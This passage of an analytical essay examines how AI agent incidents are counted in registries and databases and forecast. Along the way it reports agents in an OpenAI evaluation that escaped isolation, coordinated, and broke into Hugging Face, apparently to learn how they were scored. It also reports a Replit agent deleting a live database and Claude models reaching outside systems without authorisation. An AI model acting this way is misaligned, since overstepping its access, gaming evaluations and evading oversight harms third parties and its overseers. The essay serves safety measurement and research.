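If only half of the controls in Proofpoint's survey work, 31.5% of organisations have working protection, and the implied lag roughly doubles, from 1.37/*k* to 2.7/*k*. The longer estimate still assumes that the broken controls eventually get fixed. If half of all controls stay broken, the share of organisations with working protection can never exceed 50%, so it cannot reach the 87% that already use AI assistants.

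## Registries and case reports of AI agent incidents

Surveys can estimate how many organisations had some kind of AI incident, but they rarely describe what happened. Registries do, so they are a natural place to look for the time between an agent's deployment and the first serious harm. Kumar and colleagues released the most detailed one for agents, the Agent Incident Registry, in September 2026. It contains 184 records of real harm. Nearly half of these incidents involved no attacker, so data on how soon attackers exploit flaws can't be used to predict when incidents of this kind will happen.

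### How the registry counts

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability advisories, company disclosures, court records and news reports. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record must have a working link and a quotation that supports the event. They excluded another 52 leads that lacked this support.

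A record can describe one event, a campaign, a coordinated advisory or a single vulnerability, so a malware campaign with thousands of victims counts the same as one deleted database. Each record falls into one of four classes, based on how the event came to light.

| Disclosure class | What it covers | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | Attacks or attempted attacks outside research | 110 | 92 (84%) |
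| Safety failure | Failures that no attacker triggered | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure | Flaws in released products that someone reported through formal channels | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | Attacks that researchers carried out to show that they work | 86 | 3 (3%) |
| All | | 487 | 184 (38%) |

Under this scheme, harm counts as real only if a real party suffered it. A successful test against a live product doesn't qualify unless it affects someone outside the research. One of the three harmful demonstrations qualified because code under the demonstrators' control ran on the computers of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

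### Why the registry can't give a failure rate or a trend

The 38% mostly depends on how many harmless demonstrations the registry contains, so it does not measure the chance that an agent, or even an agent's failure, will cause harm. Kumar and colleagues test this on their main population, the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. They remove the records from the websites that supplied the most and recalculate the share with real harm.

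| Records included | Total | With real harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole main population | 336 | 81 | 24% |
| Without the largest source | 261 | 81 | 31% |
| Without the ten largest sources | 166 | 67 | 40% |

The largest source is the security blog Embrace the Red, which accounts for 75 records, none of them with real harm. If the blog had published twice as many demonstrations, the share of records with real harm would have been about 20% (81 of 411) instead of 24% (81 of 336), even though agents would have been no safer. The ten largest sources together supplied 170 records, of which only 14 involve harm. Excluding those sources raises the share to 40%, but that isn't a corrected figure either, since nobody knows how many events of each kind are missing.

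Comparisons within the registry have the same problem. In the main population, real harm appears in 8% of records on assistants, the least independent systems, and 54% of records on fully autonomous agents. This gap is not strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because 76 of the 83 records on assistants are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous agents. Among only attacks in the wild and safety failures, 6 of 7 records on assistants and 30 of 33 on fully autonomous agents involve real harm, and these shares are too close to show any difference.

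A failure rate would also need a measure of exposure, such as agent-hours. Public disclosures don't provide one, because almost nobody reports an agent that worked as intended or a control that stopped an attack. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources give no information about how well any control worked.

Kumar and colleagues reject time trends for similar reasons. The mix of sources changes from year to year as journalists, regulators and researchers take more interest in agents. The data for 2026 also stop on 5 September. Scaling up the count to a full year wouldn't fix this, since some earlier incidents will become known only later.

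Some counts are nevertheless rising fast. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 199 incidents in which an action chosen by an agent caused harm or served an attacker's goal. Those with no attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about a sevenfold increase at a yearly rate. Those with an attacker grew much more slowly over the same periods, from 50 to 59.

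Part of that increase may come from disclosure. By subtraction, 27 of the 90 incidents without an attacker came from AI companies' own evaluations, which the public usually hears about only if a company reports them. Use was also growing quickly, with downloads of MCP servers rising 175-fold in about a year in Stein's data. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but incidents could easily have risen sevenfold even as the number per hour of use fell.

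As a worked example of this, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users sought support about it. The number of such responses rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Conversations on the subject rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a harmful response fell from 60% to 33%.

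These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbots. The researchers' model gives a 59% probability that exposure grew while harm per conversation fell, and a 32% probability that the data are insufficient to tell. They left cyberattacks unclassified because attackers don't disclose how often they try, and failed attempts go unreported.

### The share of harm without an attacker

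The registry is more useful for showing the kinds of harm agents have been involved in. Of the 184 records of harm, 87 (47%) are safety failures, to which time to exploitation does not apply.

Exploitation data could describe at most the other 97 records (53%). Some of these attacks used no disclosed flaw. The registry's categories also include malicious add-ons and deliberate misuse of an agent, neither of which requires a vulnerability with a CVE.

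The 47% includes physical autonomous systems without generative AI, which are not agents in the usual sense. The full registry has 44 records on these systems, and 43 of them involve harm. In the main population, which excludes these records, 34 of the 81 harmful records (42%) involved no attacker.

Wang and colleagues report a much higher share, with no attacker in 62 (86%) of their 72 incidents with harm in the wild. The difference probably comes from what they count. They include only harm that a language-model agent caused through a tool, and they exclude agents with malicious owners, which removes many cases of criminals using AI. They had a model label the 72 incidents again without seeing the first labels, and for 66 of them it agreed on whether there was an attacker. Even if all six disagreements were attacks that the first labels had missed, the share would be 78%.

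Time-to-exploit figures therefore leave out between two-fifths and six-sevenths of the known harmful incidents in which an agent acted. The share among all such incidents, including undetected ones, could fall outside this range because a deleted database is much easier to notice than a quiet data theft.

Research on agents has concentrated on attacks. Only two of Wang and colleagues' 72 harmful incidents were prompt injections, compared with 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on released products. According to Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, real attackers still prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords. Safety tests can have the same emphasis. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every case involved an attacker. (Their employer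 sells security products for agents, so they have an interest in showing that existing tests miss something.)

### Three databases with different counting units

Two older databases cover all kinds of AI. The AI Incident Database relies on public submissions, and the OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports automatically.

| | Agent Incident Registry | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
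| Definition | Harm, attempted attacks, flaws and demonstrations involving agents | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part | Incidents: actual harm. Hazards: events that could plausibly lead to harm |
| Source | 17 kinds of public source | Public submissions, mainly news articles | News articles from a commercial service |
| Who decides | Researchers | Human editors | Language models |
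| Counting unit | Event, campaign, advisory or flaw | Event or connected episode, with any number of reports attached | Cluster of news articles |
| Size in 2026 | 487 records | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

The OECD monitor has more than six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, although Mengesha and colleagues think the two draw on largely the same news. Much of the difference could come from how each one treats repeated coverage.

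The AI Incident Database normally records a lawsuit or an official investigation as another report on the original incident. It had about four reports per incident in May 2026, based on the report count in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). Coverage depends on a small group of people. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 84% of which came from 123 named contributors.

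The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, later articles are likely to become a separate event. An accident and a lawsuit over it a year later could therefore appear as two incidents.

The OECD also switched to classifying incidents with language models in November 2024, the same month Anthropic released MCP. Until the OECD finishes reclassifying its older entries, any difference between incidents recorded before and after MCP's launch could partly reflect the change in method.

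Mengesha and colleagues' search for harmful chatbot responses illustrates how much the counting unit matters. All four rows below describe the same problem over the same two years.

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Almost tenfold |
| Individual cases among those entries, without duplicates or general stories | 1 | 3 | Threefold |
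| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | Sixfold |
| Harmful events described in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000-fold |

Two broad reports, one of them about an OpenAI statement on its users, account for nearly all of the jump in the last row. The researchers' estimate of harm per conversation fell, and none of the four rows corresponds to it. The OECD's own analysis, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, tracks how the share of media coverage shifts between 14 themes and doesn't treat the monitor's data as a rate of harm.

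Incident dates can also be inaccurate. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets the incident date as the day of the harmful event if editors can establish it. Otherwise, they may use the date of a lawsuit, the first public report or, as a last resort, the main source's publication. These fallback dates are later than the event, so they overstate the time from launch to incident, much as late catalogue listings do for software flaws. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 records they first collected, usually because a number, date or model name was wrong.

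Neither the AI Incident Database nor the Agent Incident Registry has a standard field for a product's launch date. An analyst measuring the time from deployment to harm has to find that date elsewhere and decide which version of the product to use. Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping the same name.

### Four cases from launch to harm

The launch dates below are the commonly reported ones.

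| Case | Public launch | Event | Wait from launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot, November 2023 | Demonstration, June 2025 | 19 months, with no documented harm |
| Replit | Replit's agent, September 2024 | Database deletion, July 2025 | 10 months |
| Hugging Face | None for the main model | Break-in, July 2026 | Undefined |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Three models, one of them internal | Break-ins, the earliest in April 2026 | Undefined for the internal model |

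EchoLeak is the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers demonstrated in June 2025. Pustozerova and colleagues list its CVE number, so it could appear in a time-to-exploit dataset. The paper that describes it has "real-world" in its title, but Kumar and colleagues count the attack as a demonstration. The AI Incident Database's rules would exclude it by default, and the OECD's definitions would make it a hazard. The 19 months therefore measure how long researchers took to find and publish an attack, and a lag measured to the first real harm would not yet have an end date.

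In the **Replit** case, the agent caused real harm by deleting a database that belonged to a company called SaaStr. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. According to the public explanation, the agent's development work shared a database with the live site.

Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by rebuilding the situation offline. Their agents had to fix a bug in a program whose tests wiped whatever database they ran on. Current models deleted the live database's contents in about half of the runs when the tests shared that database, and in none of the 15 runs when the tests used a temporary one.

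The product had been on sale for ten months, but the danger to SaaStr began only when the agent gained access to the live database. For accidents like this one, the lag may be better measured from the start of access than from the product's release, but incident databases don't record when access began.

After agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. According to OpenAI, the agents obtained credentials and some internal data,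 and copied four private code repositories.

The evaluation began on 7 or 8 July 2026, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and made its role public on 21 July.

These dates give several possible intervals. The break-in came three or four days after the evaluation started, and 64 days after 8 May, when, as OpenAI later found, an agent in training tried and failed to get around its network restrictions. The interval from public release can't be measured, because the model behind most of the activity was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

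Measuring the lag from public release therefore leaves out this incident, even though it harmed a real company. The 20 months in the earlier platform comparison are counted from the release of MCP, so they measure the age of the protocol rather than the age of the model that did the damage. To include such cases, the count would have to start when a developer first runs a model with access to tools, and usually only the developer knows that date.

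The fourth case came to light after the Hugging Face disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that the company found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it on. The earliest incident dated from April and went unreported for roughly three months, so a count of agent incidents made in June would have missed it.

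Unlike the public registries, Anthropic's review also includes a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate comes from tests with some safeguards switched off, so it is a poor guide to ordinary use. But AI companies also keep logs of ordinary use, and they could calculate a similar rate from those.

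## Forecasts built on incident data

Most forecasters don't have access to logs like Anthropic's. Two published forecasts instead extend counts of media-reported AI incidents to 2030, without allowing for how much people use AI. A third study tried to correct such counts, but the corrected counts still didn't match official records of self-driving car collisions. Data like these could support a forecast of how many agent incidents of familiar kinds a database will record in the next few months, but not yet a forecast of how much harm agents will do.

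### Extending the OECD's monthly counts

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) used the OECD monitor's counts of incidents and hazards from January 2018 to October 2024. The monthly counts averaged about 20 in 2018, passed 500 by late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024.

The researchers projected them forward with *exponential smoothing*, which estimates the current level as a weighted average of past counts:

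$$s_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)s_{t-1}.$$

Here *y*ₜ is the count in month *t*, *s*ₜ is the smoothed level, and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.3, the latest month gets 30% of the weight, the month before it 21%, and the one before that about 15%. Versions for growing series also smooth the monthly change and extend it into the future.

In the worst case, the count exceeds 2,500 a month by 2030. It reaches about 1,000 in the average case and falls below its 2024 level in the best case. Cebrian and colleagues link the three cases to different strengths of regulation, but smoothing uses only past counts, so the cases don't estimate the effects of regulation.

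To compare this forecast with later counts, suppose the level was 500 a month in October 2024 and grows at a constant rate until the end of 2030. By July 2026 it would be about 790 in the worst case and 610 in the average case. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026, up from about 14,783 in early May. The increase is roughly 680 a month, which is between the two cases.

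This match means little, because the OECD is still reclassifying its older records after switching to language models, and some entries added since May could describe old events. The true rate is also unclear from the OECD's description of its method, which gives an average of about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

The new method also changed the past incident counts behind the forecast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* charts the OECD's monthly incident counts from 2020 onwards. The count peaks at 435 in January 2026, and the latest six-month average is 326. No month in early 2024 comes close to 844, the peak in the old series.

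Stanford's chart leaves out hazards, which made up about 37% of the monitor's entries earlier in 2026. Including them in that proportion would raise the count from 435 to about 690, still well below 844. To score the forecast fairly, someone would have to keep running the old classifier on new articles.

Even a consistent count of incidents would reflect the amount of news about AI. The OECD notes that the number of incidents has risen, but their share of all AI news has fallen.

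### A growth curve for the AI Incident Database

A forecast from November 2025 uses the AI Incident Database's yearly totals instead. It relies on *Poisson regression*, a standard method for counts of separate events. The core of the model is

$$\ln \mu_y = a + b\,y + c\,\max(0,\,y-2021),$$

where μ_y is the expected number of incidents in year *y*. The total grows by a constant percentage each year until 2021 and by a different constant percentage afterwards. The forecasters added this change of slope because the recorded totals began to climb faster around then. They also gave recent years more weight and added a step that prevents implausible falls.

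The median forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, or about 45% a year, with a 90% range of roughly 1,250 to 2,500 for 2030. That range is about 4 to 8 times the 2025 forecast. The forecasters describe it as a 6- to 11-fold increase on 2025 because they divide by 215, which their table gives as the total for 2024.

They tested the model by predicting each year from 2022 to 2024 using only data from earlier years. They compared its predictions with a naive baseline, the average of the previous three years scaled up by recent growth.

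| Year | Recorded incidents | Error of the Poisson model | Error of the naive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 7 | about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 11 | 55 |
| Average | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The baseline was closer in two of the three years. The Poisson model has the smaller average error only because it was much closer in 2024, when the total jumped. It could be better at forecasting sudden growth, but one year is too little evidence to tell.

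The tests also gave the model some help, because a forecaster at the end of 2021 would have had no reason to put a change of slope at 2021 and no later data from which to estimate it. None of the tests forecast more than one year ahead, while the main result is for five years ahead.

The forecasters then adjusted the width of their 90% ranges until all three test years fell inside. This can't show that the ranges are reliable, because the same three years set the width. Even ranges that contain the true value only half the time would contain all three values 12.5% of the time. The one-year ranges in the tests averaged 1.68 times the yearly total (if that is how the forecasters measured relative width), but the range for 2030 is only about 0.66 times its median, although uncertainty should grow with the length of the forecast.

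In the first result since the forecast, Stanford HAI reports 362 incidents for 2025, 20% more than the median forecast of 302. Repeating the previous year's growth would have given 310, which is slightly closer. The total for 2024 has also changed, from 215 to 233.

The median forecast for 2026 is 438. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 109 new entries from February to April, a rate of 436 a year. That is close to the forecast, but he notes that the entries don't all describe events from those months. In the following roundup, editors at the AI Incident Database (2026) explain that some new entries came from working through older reporting. They warn against treating that batch's clusters on Kosovo, self-driving cars and chatbots as measures of how often harm occurs.

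### Correcting for delay, exposure and attention

Public-health agencies have long had to work with late and incomplete case counts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies some of these agencies' methods to the AI Incident Database.

The first correction is for **reporting delay**, which makes recent months look quieter than they were (another case of right truncation). If *n* incidents from a given month are in the database so far, and past experience suggests that a share *F*(*d*) arrives within *d* days, the corrected count is

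$$\hat N = \frac{n}{F(d)}.$$

Self-driving car incidents took an average of 170 days to appear in a report. A few very late reports account for much of that average, and the fitted delay curve has a median of only about 17 days. On that curve, 59% of incidents appear within 30 days and 82% within 180. A count of ten incidents taken after 30 days would therefore be corrected to about 17, and a count of ten taken after 180 days to about 12.

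This correction works only if new reports arrive as quickly as old ones did. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), the median delay since 2021 is one day, whereas incidents from before 2019 often took years to be reported. The correction can also make the estimate for the latest month very uncertain. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues let it raise the recorded count up to fivefold.

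The second correction divides incidents by exposure. Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report how far the cars drive themselves. Between December 2020 and November 2024 they reported 23.4 million miles, and the AI Incident Database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The counts were roughly flat while the rate per mile seemed to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growing use drives the counts rather than growing danger. But the fall isn't statistically significant, and some of the incidents happened outside California.

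No one reports a usage figure for deepfakes comparable to miles driven, so the researchers used the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, giving less weight to older popularity. This measures interest in the software and could miss people who make deepfakes with commercial services.

The third correction is for **media attention**, measured by Google searches for "deepfake". A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more recorded incidents, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. It is also hard to interpret, because a real wave of deepfakes would itself increase searches.

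After these corrections, the jump in deepfake risk appears in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. The researchers then fitted three standard forecasting models to the delay-corrected counts.

| Model | Deepfake incidents a month, next 12 months | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 2.6 | 0 to 6 |
| ARIMA | 8.8 | 5 to 12 |
| Prophet | 16.4 | 12 to 21 |

The highest forecast is more than six times the lowest, and their ranges don't overlap. Each range includes only the uncertainty within one model, so a reader who saw just one forecast would be far too confident in it. The models differ mainly in whether they treat the recent surge as a temporary peak, a new normal level or the start of further growth, and the incident counts alone aren't enough to determine which is right.

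### Self-driving cars as a test

Self-driving cars are one of the few AI technologies whose incident data can be checked against a regulator's records. Companies testing them on California's public roads must report every collision within ten days, whether or not journalists notice it.

Abraham and colleagues collected 75 self-driving car incidents from the AI Incident Database, covered by 565 media reports between July 2014 and February 2025. They compared these with California's collision reports from January 2019 onwards. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.123, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Shifting the media series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised this to 0.199, which still wasn't statistically significant. (The calculations use 85 months, although the stated dates are only 74 months apart, so the exact values may need correcting.)

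The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", based on the level and trend of incidents. The two series gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, while chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was

$$\kappa = \frac{0.153-0.097}{1-0.097} = 0.062,$$

where 1 would be full agreement.

Incident counts based on media coverage can rise while actual incidents fall. In October 2023, the self-driving car company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database rose as media coverage increased.

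The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI Incident Database, because California's records include minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. The database could be a better guide to serious harm than to all collisions. Its counts are also noisy because they are very small, at four a month or fewer. If collisions averaged nine a month with a standard deviation of five, a database that recorded one in twelve at random would have a correlation of about 0.45 with the full record. The observed correlation of 0.123 is much lower, so noise is probably not the whole explanation.

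Abraham and colleagues conclude that the models are not enough without experts who know where and how companies use a technology. To illustrate this, they read the incident reports themselves, excluded Tesla's cars, which had human supervisors, and identified three changes: Waymo's first California incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023.

This reading is plausible, but it rests on a much weaker test than the one the models failed. The researchers already knew how the industry had developed, and they didn't compare their judgement with that of other experts who hadn't seen the collision data. A better test would have several panels classify each month using only what was public at the time.

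### A forecast for agents

A forecast for agents can combine the quantities from earlier sections. For one kind of incident over a fixed period, the expected number is

$$\mu = E\,h\,(1-c\,e).$$

*E* is exposure, and *h* is the hazard per unit of exposure without the control. *c* is the share of exposure that the control covers, and *e* is the share of incidents it prevents within that share. *c* must be a share of use, not of organisations. If the 60% of companies that have a control run 90% of all agent-hours, *c* is 0.9.

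Forecasts need to account for safety controls because controls can reverse a trend. Cebrian and colleagues found that the number of prompts people shared for getting around ChatGPT's safeguards grew until OpenAI updated ChatGPT in June 2023, and then fell. A forecast that only extended the earlier growth would have missed the decline.

A second step turns incidents into database entries:

$$R(d) = \mu\,r\,F(d).$$

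Here *r* is the share of incidents that the database will ever record, and *F*(*d*) is again the share of those that arrive within *d* days.

This **illustrative** example covers one quarter and one kind of incident, in which an agent destroys live data without an attacker. Suppose agents run for 200 million hours and would cause one such incident per million hours without controls. If a control covers 60% of those hours and prevents half of the incidents in them, the expected number of incidents is 200 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 140. If 10% of incidents ever reach the incident database, and 80% of those do so within six months, the database will include about 11 of the 140 within six months.

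The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Recorded incidents, low to high input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours (millions) | 100 | 200 | 400 | 6 to 22 |
| Incidents per million hours, without the control | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1 to 112 |
| Control coverage | 40% | 60% | 80% | 13 to 10 |
| Control effectiveness | 20% | 50% | 80% | 14 to 8 |
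| Share ever recorded | 3.3% | 10% | 30% | 4 to 34 |
| Share of those recorded within six months | 70% | 80% | 90% | 10 to 13 |

If each row gives an independent 90% range and the errors are roughly log-normal, the combined range runs from about 1 to 160 recorded incidents. The hazard contributes 75% of the variance on a logarithmic scale, the share of incidents ever recorded contributes 17%, and exposure contributes 7%. The other three inputs together contribute less than 2%.

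Even good logs would leave a lot of uncertainty about the hazard, so a hundredfold range may not be too wide. Anthropic found three break-ins in 141,006 evaluation runs. With so few events, the true rate in those tests could be from a fifth of the observed rate to almost three times as high. The rate in ordinary use could be very different, and automated monitoring doesn't catch everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

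### What the model could and couldn't predict

Recorded incidents are much easier to predict than actual ones, because a forecaster doesn't need to know *h* and *r* separately. Suppose the database has recorded 20 incidents of this kind, and both exposure and the method of recording are well documented. The number of *recorded* incidents per agent-hour is then known to within about 37% either way. If controls and reporting stay the same, the forecast of 11 has a range of about 5 to 25, before allowing for some random variation in the count itself. Almost four-fifths of the uncertainty in that range comes from not knowing how much people will use agents.

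A forecast of how many incidents will be recorded could be accurate even though nobody knows how much harm occurred. Eleven entries in an incident database would represent about 110 incidents if 10% of incidents were recorded, but only about 37 if 30% were.

The model is of little use for predicting new kinds of incident, because they have no past rate. Even if agents have run for 200 million hours without a certain kind of accident, the true rate could be as high as three per 200 million hours (the usual 95% upper limit). If use doubles next quarter, up to six such accidents would be consistent with the data.

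**Rare severe events** are also hard to forecast from incident data, and their severity adds to the problem because the average loss per incident can depend mostly on one disaster that hasn't happened yet. A long list of deleted databases is little help in estimating the chance of an agent disabling a hospital network, because different safeguards would have to fail.

Correlated failures violate the assumption that incidents happen independently. An average of 14 incidents a quarter could come from unrelated accidents, in which case most quarters would have between 8 and 20. The same average could also come from a 1% chance each quarter that a faulty update to a widely used model causes 1,400 incidents at once. These two situations call for very different preparations.

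Forecasters can allow for moderate clustering with a *negative binomial* distribution, whose variance is μ + αμ² instead of the Poisson's μ. Abraham and colleagues tried several values of α for deepfakes, and 0.5 fitted best. With a mean (μ) of 11 incidents, this value raises the standard deviation from 3.3 to about 8.5. The distribution still wouldn't predict a shared failure of a kind that has never happened.

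### Scoring a forecast

A forecast should include a range, and the scoring rule should reward ranges that are both narrow and reliable. For a 90% range from *l* to *u* and an outcome *y*, the *interval score* is

$$S = (u-l) + 20\max(0,\,l-y) + 20\max(0,\,y-u),$$

and lower is better. Here is how it treats the two ranges from the agent example.

| Recorded incidents | Score for the range 5 to 25 | Score for the range 1 to 160 |
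|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 159 |
| 30 | 120 | 159 |
| 40 | 320 | 159 |

The narrow range scores better at 12 and even at 30, where it misses slightly. At 40 it scores worse because it was too narrow. If a forecast gives a probability for every possible count, the *log score* uses more of that information. It is −ln *p*, where *p* is the forecast probability of the count that occurred. Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

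A fair test also has to prevent later knowledge from leaking in. One design would work as follows.

1. At the end of December 2026, save a copy of the database and fix the definitions, the kinds of incident and the code.
2. Forecast the number of incidents of each kind that will occur from January to March 2027 and enter the database by the end of September.
3. In October 2027, compare the forecasts with the outcomes, using the definitions from step 1.
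4. Score simple baselines on the same outcomes. One would repeat the last quarter's count, another would repeat its growth rate, and a third would assume that incidents grow in line with exposure.
5. Repeat this every quarter without changing earlier forecasts.

Forecasting five kinds of incident for eight quarters would give 40 forecasts. If the 90% ranges are well calibrated, about four outcomes should fall outside them. Eight or more would do so by chance only about 4% of the time if the forecasts were independent, but they wouldn't be entirely, because one surge in use could affect every kind of incident in a quarter. This is still a much stronger check than the three years available for the Poisson model, although the full results wouldn't arrive until mid-2029.

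The exposure baseline is the most useful one. If a complicated model can't forecast better than this baseline, its hazard, control and reporting terms aren't yet adding information.

### Reporting duties in the EU and California

New laws will supply some incident data that doesn't depend on journalists. Sidhu and colleagues set out what each law requires.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 |
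|---|---|---|
| Event | "Serious incident" | "Critical safety incident" |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from loss of control of a frontier model or from theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
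| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

New York's RAISE Act has adopted California's definition. An earlier version of the act would have covered only disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused a billion dollars in damage.

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Article 73 covers high-risk systems and was due to apply from 2 August 2026 under the Act's original timetable. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for these systems until as late as December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. For several years, there may therefore be too few Article 73 reports to support a forecast.

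Many agent incidents would fall outside both laws. The Replit deletion harmed one company's data and injured nobody. The Hugging Face break-in caused no reported death or injury, so it wouldn't meet California's test for loss of control, though it might count as deception. The EU's definition also excludes near misses, which could provide early warning of more serious failures.

When reporting becomes mandatory, recorded incidents will probably rise even if agents become no more dangerous. In the illustrative example, raising the share of incidents ever recorded from 10% to 30% would triple the count. Forecasters should therefore keep mandatory reports in a separate series from counts based on media coverage.

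As Sidhu and colleagues describe them, neither law requires companies to report how much their systems are used. Under California's rules for testing self-driving cars, companies must report both collisions and miles driven. An equivalent rule for agents could require each provider to report its monthly agent-hours or tool calls, broken down by what the agents have permission to do.
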